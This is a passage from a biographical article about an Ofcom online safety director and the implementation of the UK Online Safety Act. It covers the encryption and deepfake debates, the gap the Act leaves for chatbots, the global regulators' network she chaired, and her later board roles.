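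Free-expression campaigners worried instead that companies would remove too much. A company that risks losing 10% of its turnover has a reason to delete lawful posts when in doubt, and Woods's lower standard of proof would make that more likely. Monica Horten, who writes on internet policy, drew attention to the range of content the drafts covered, from online fraud to unlawful migration and "even public protests" (Horten 2023, *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom replied to such concerns that it would uphold freedom of expression and would not rule on individual posts. That addresses the fear of direct state censorship, but not of excessive removal by companies protecting themselves.

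The sharpest dispute over free expression concerned encryption. The Act lets Ofcom require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material. WhatsApp and digital rights groups argued that scanning encrypted messages would break their encryption. As the Act required, Ofcom left private and end-to-end encrypted messages out of its hash-matching proposal, though encrypted services still had to reduce the risk of abuse in other ways. Whitehead told The Verge that Ofcom would consult on the scanning power in 2024.

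MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, were more concerned about delay. In February 2024 they warned that the public might be disappointed if the Act brought no tangible change soon. Full implementation had slipped from 2025 to 2026, according to LBC's *New online safety law may disappoint public without ‘tangible’ change, say MPs*, and the committee wanted to know how Ofcom would deal with companies that refused to engage. Ofcom replied that it was on track and that the committee had recognised its "swift start", according to the Jersey Evening Post. The timetable for the extra duties on the largest services then slipped again. In November 2023 Ofcom had expected to be able to enforce these duties by early 2026, but by October 2024 it expected only to be consulting on them at that point.

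Ofcom's witnesses were Dawes and Jessica Smith, a principal for online safety, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Whitehead did not give evidence to the committee.

### Generative AI and deepfakes

In the Verge interview, Whitehead said of AI, "We're not regulating the technology, we're regulating the context." She meant that the Act applies to content regardless of how it was made. It covers an AI-generated image of child abuse because the image is child abuse material, and a deepfake used in a scam because fraud is illegal. Parliament therefore did not need to amend the Act each time a new image generator appeared.

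Ofcom's discussion paper *Deepfake Defences*, published on 23 July 2024, covered the subject in more detail. It defined deepfakes as audio-visual content generated or altered with AI that misrepresents someone or something. Some demean people, for instance in fake sexual videos, while others are used to defraud them or spread disinformation.

In a poll for Ofcom the month before, 43% of people aged 16 and over and half of children aged 8 to 15 said they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. These figures are uncertain because only 9% of the older group felt confident they could recognise one.

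The paper set out four kinds of response. Developers can prevent harmful deepfakes by filtering users' requests and their models' training data. Developers and platforms can embed watermarks or labels, and platforms can detect fakes and enforce rules against the people who post them. Ofcom acknowledged that each has weaknesses. Filters may block political satire, and people can remove some watermarks. A label does little to protect a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video, since the video can harm her even if viewers know it is fake.

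The paper also showed the limits of the approach Whitehead had described. The Act mainly applies to services where people encounter content, including any chatbots within its scope, and does not generally cover companies that develop AI models. Ofcom could require a social network to assess the risk from illegal deepfakes, but it could only urge a developer to test its models and delay releasing a dangerous one. Ofcom said it would continue to talk to the government about possible gaps in the law.

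Whitehead did not discuss those gaps in her comment in Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024). She said illegal deepfakes could have "devastating consequences" and often targeted women. She promised guidance on protecting women and girls, and said Ofcom would have a broad range of enforcement powers against platforms that failed in their duties. Ofcom suggested the four responses for debate and did not require them.

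Apart from these two statements, she said little in public about generative AI while at Ofcom. *What generative AI means for the communications sector*, by her colleagues Dellot, Harling and Smith, had discussed it in June 2023, and Ofcom submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on large language models later that year. In March 2024 the Commons Education Committee planned to ask two other directors, Mark Bunting and Yih-Choung Teh, whether Ofcom needed further powers to deal with AI, according to FE News' *Ofcom and Schools Minister quizzed on Online Safety Act*. Ofcom published its open letter on how the Act applies to chatbots in November 2024, after Whitehead had left.

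### The letter during the August 2024 riots

Violent disorder broke out in several parts of the UK after an attack in Southport in the summer of 2024. Ofcom made a public statement on 5 August and within days published an open letter to online services, which Whitehead signed. Desmarais (2024) reported on the letter for Euronews on 8 August.

The new duties were not yet in force. Whitehead explained in Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers* that Ofcom could rely only on older rules, which required UK-based video-sharing platforms to protect users from videos likely to incite violence or hatred. She told those platforms that Ofcom expected their systems to anticipate and respond to such videos. She could only urge other services not to wait for the new duties, telling them "you can act now".

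She also told companies that once Ofcom published its final codes, they would have three months to assess their risks, and would then have to act against illegal content, which could include "certain instances of disinformation". Some of the most widely used sites would later have to apply their own terms of service consistently, including any bans on hate speech or harmful disinformation. Telecoms.com had attacked this duty when Ofcom hired her. Ofcom cannot decide what those terms contain, so a company could rewrite them to allow more content.

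The letter does not show that any company changed what it was doing because of it, and Whitehead wrote in it that some services had already taken "proactive approaches". At the government's request, Ofcom later examined how illegal material may have spread after the attack and how services responded. *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes to the Secretary of State* (Dawes, 2024) reported the findings on 22 October, after Whitehead had left Ofcom.

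## Leaving Ofcom and later work

When Whitehead signed the letter about the August 2024 riots, she had a few weeks left in the job. According to Ofcom's note of its board meeting on 17 July, she would step down in mid-September to become a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she had earned her master's degree. She would remain chair of the Global Online Safety Regulators Network (GOSRN) through December, which kept her in regular contact with Ofcom. The fellowship is the only reason on record for her departure. She had run the Online Safety Group for about 17 months, fewer than 11 of them after the Act passed.

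Some biographies give a later date for her departure from Ofcom. Informa's page on its directors dates her post there from April 2023 to "late 2024", probably because she chaired the network on Ofcom's behalf until December. A biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, lists her as the network's current chair but describes the Ofcom directorship as a post she had recently left.

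Lindsey Fussell, who had led Ofcom's networks and communications group for eight years, took over temporarily, and Ofcom expected her to stay in the role for six months. On 5 December 2024 Ofcom named Oliver Griffiths as the permanent replacement. He had been chief executive of the Trade Remedies Authority, which defends UK businesses against unfair trade practices, and before that had been responsible for trade negotiations with the United States. Earlier he had worked in corporate law and at a financial technology start-up, but not at a social network or search engine, so the objection to Whitehead's years at Google did not apply to him.

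### What Ofcom finished without her

Ofcom published its final codes on illegal content in December 2024, three months after Whitehead left. Companies had until mid-March 2025 to assess their risks, and the duties to act on illegal content began that month. The duties to protect children, including age checks, took effect in July 2025.

Whitehead therefore led the work on the drafts but not the final decisions or the enforcement. Eight weeks after she left, Fussell was still advising companies to prepare by following measures in the draft codes, which Whitehead's group had written and consulted on. These measures included naming a person accountable for compliance and training enough moderators. The group's work probably shaped much of the final text, but the public record does not show how much it had settled by September.

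Enforcement is more clearly the work of her successors. In 2023 she would not say whether X was cooperating with Ofcom, and during the riots she could only urge most services to act. By October 2026, Ofcom had received X's first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content, and was investigating Grok, the chatbot available on X. The following month Ofcom set stronger rules on child abuse material, which it announced in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

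The early results for children were disappointing. At a hearing on 3 November 2026, Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee that had examined the DRCF five years earlier, told witnesses that a recent Ofcom report had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). Whitehead's group had designed the first version of the children's codes, so the finding has some bearing on her work. But it doesn't show whether the cause was weak design, slow compliance or cautious enforcement, and nine months is a short time to judge any of them.

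### Chatbots and the gap in the Act

Ofcom's fullest early statement on chatbots, *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), also came after she left. Fussell signed it on 8 November. Two recent incidents prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after forming a relationship with a chatbot, and users of a chatbot platform had made bots imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Fussell explained that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other on the service or create chatbots for others to use. It also covers AI tools that search more than one website or database, and those that can produce pornographic material.

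That leaves a gap, which Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* acknowledged in December 2025. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. For example, a chatbot that answers a health question from live websites is a search service, while one that answers the same question from its training alone may be outside the law. Whitehead had said that Ofcom was regulating the context and not the technology. That principle works well for a deepfake on a social network, but a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit an Act that Parliament wrote around people sharing and searching for content.

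In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close what he called a "legal loophole", DW reported. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, gave ministers the power to extend the Online Safety Act's duties to AI services. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), this was only a first step, because ministers still had to use the power. The Act also criminalised making or supplying AI tools designed to produce child abuse images or fake intimate images. This covers some of the developers whom Ofcom could only urge to behave responsibly in its 2024 deepfakes paper.

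A second law passed that day, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular online services or features. The government had consulted on minimum ages and time limits for chatbots. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records that on 8 September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture and digital secretary, told MPs about the government's next steps on protecting children online. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported in November that children used chatbots more than adults did, and that both turned to them for companionship. The 2023 Act, as Parliament passed it, imposes no duties on one-to-one chatbots that meet all three of Ofcom's conditions. Whether they are brought under the Act depends on how ministers use their new powers.

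### Chairing the regulators' network

GOSRN, which Whitehead chaired throughout 2024, began in November 2022 as a forum for independent online safety regulators. Australia's eSafety Commissioner was its first chair. By the end of 2024 it had nine member regulators, from Australia, Fiji, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovakia, South Africa, South Korea and the UK. It also had 16 observers, including charities, public bodies and other regulators. Like the DRCF, it cannot give its members orders.

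The Global Online Safety Regulators Network's main task was what members called regulatory coherence. A company that operates in nine countries may have to assess the same risk in nine different ways, and regulators may be unable to compare the data they each receive from it. The network's *Position Statement on Regulatory Coherence*, published in May 2024, set out how members would try to reduce such differences. They would try to find common safety measures, develop shared metrics for assessing risk, and ask companies similar questions so that the data would be comparable. Regulators that receive complaints from users would share what they learned. If a company repeatedly broke the rules in several countries, Ofcom said, members "might consider working more closely on investigations and enforcement action".

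The cautious wording is justified because each regulator works under its own law, and the network could align their methods but not the laws themselves. Members also saw some value in the differences, since comparing the results of different approaches could help governments write better rules later.

In October the network published a regulatory index comparing its members' functions, the harms and services they cover, and their enforcement powers. Ofcom's *Global regulators publish index of online safety powers* (2024) presented it as a way to help regulators and companies understand those differences. Whitehead had left Ofcom by then but still chaired the network. The index resembles the research portal that the DRCF launched in her first months there, in that both gathered existing information before members tried anything more ambitious. It could save a company some legal research, but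 it doesn't remove any of the company's duties.

The network also set up two working groups in 2024. Ofcom chaired the one on technology, which discussed age checks, encryption, synthetic media and AI-generated child abuse material. The Australian regulator chaired the other, on education and public awareness. Members held a separate session on transparency reports, which companies publish to explain how they handle harmful content.

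In December the network published its first annual report and a plan for 2025 to 2027. The plan's priorities were coherence, better evidence about what works, and sharing information to help enforce the rules. According to Ofcom's *Global Online Safety Regulators Network sets out priorities for next three years* (2024), regulators had found informal sharing one of the most valuable parts of the network. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because such conversations leave little public trace. The published record from Whitehead's year consists of a statement of intent, a comparison of laws and a plan, with no example of a company changing a service because of the network.

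Ofcom continued to chair the Global Online Safety Regulators Network in 2025, with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, as vice-chair. Members agreed that an executive board with two-year terms would lead the network from 2026. In the network's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ofcom wrote that members were moving from developing their rules to enforcing them, and that the network had started to carry out the three-year plan, which members had drawn up under Whitehead.

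### Oxford and AI safety

Whitehead's fellowship began in October 2024. Her Oxford Internet Institute profile gives no end date and lists her research interests as online safety, AI safety, AI assurance and corporate governance. AI assurance means checking, often through an outside audit, whether an AI system works as its developer claims and is safe enough for its purpose. This interest follows from the DRCF's work on auditing algorithms while she was there.

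She has published little on these subjects since. The profile lists no publications, and her one substantial signed statement after leaving Ofcom is the chair's note in the Global Online Safety Regulators Network's *Annual Report 2024* (2024). In it she described the network's growth, called the three-year plan "a milestone", thanked the South African regulator, which had served as vice-chair, and predicted "a bright future" for the network. The note does not discuss AI, although the report mentions the technology group's work on it, so her views on auditing AI systems or on the chatbots that the Online Safety Act leaves out cannot be inferred from it. Her research interests show what she meant to focus on, but they are not evidence of findings or of a position.

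### Board posts and rugby

Most of Whitehead's other known work since 2024 has been on boards. Several of these posts began before she left Ofcom, and some of the pages that list them are undated or out of date.

| Post | Began | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informa, non-executive director | August 2019; audit committee chair from June 2021 | Listed on an undated page that also mentions her NatWest post |
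| British Olympic Association, non-executive director | May 2021 | Listed on the same Informa page |
| Women's Rugby World Cup 2025, chair of the board | January 2023 | Tournament ended in September 2025 |
| Oxford Internet Institute, visiting policy fellow | October 2024 | No end date on her profile |
| NatWest Group, non-executive director | 8 January 2025 | Listed alongside a director appointed in July 2026 |
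| Frontier Economics, advisory council member | Date not published | Listed on an undated page that still calls her chair of the World Cup |

The evidence is strongest for her post at NatWest, one of the UK's largest banks. NatWest Group's *Board of Directors* lists her as an independent non-executive director. She joined less than four months after leaving Ofcom. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the four regulators she had coordinated at the DRCF, regulates the bank, but she had left the DRCF job nearly two years earlier. Frontier Economics, a consultancy whose work includes regulation and competition, describes her as a "technology and media executive turned digital policy leader". None of the posts in the table is with a large social media or search company, so on this evidence she had not returned to the part of the industry she had regulated.

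She took the rugby post three months before she started at Ofcom and held it throughout her time there. England hosted the tournament in August and September 2025. In the New Year Honours announced that December, she became an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) for services to women's rugby.
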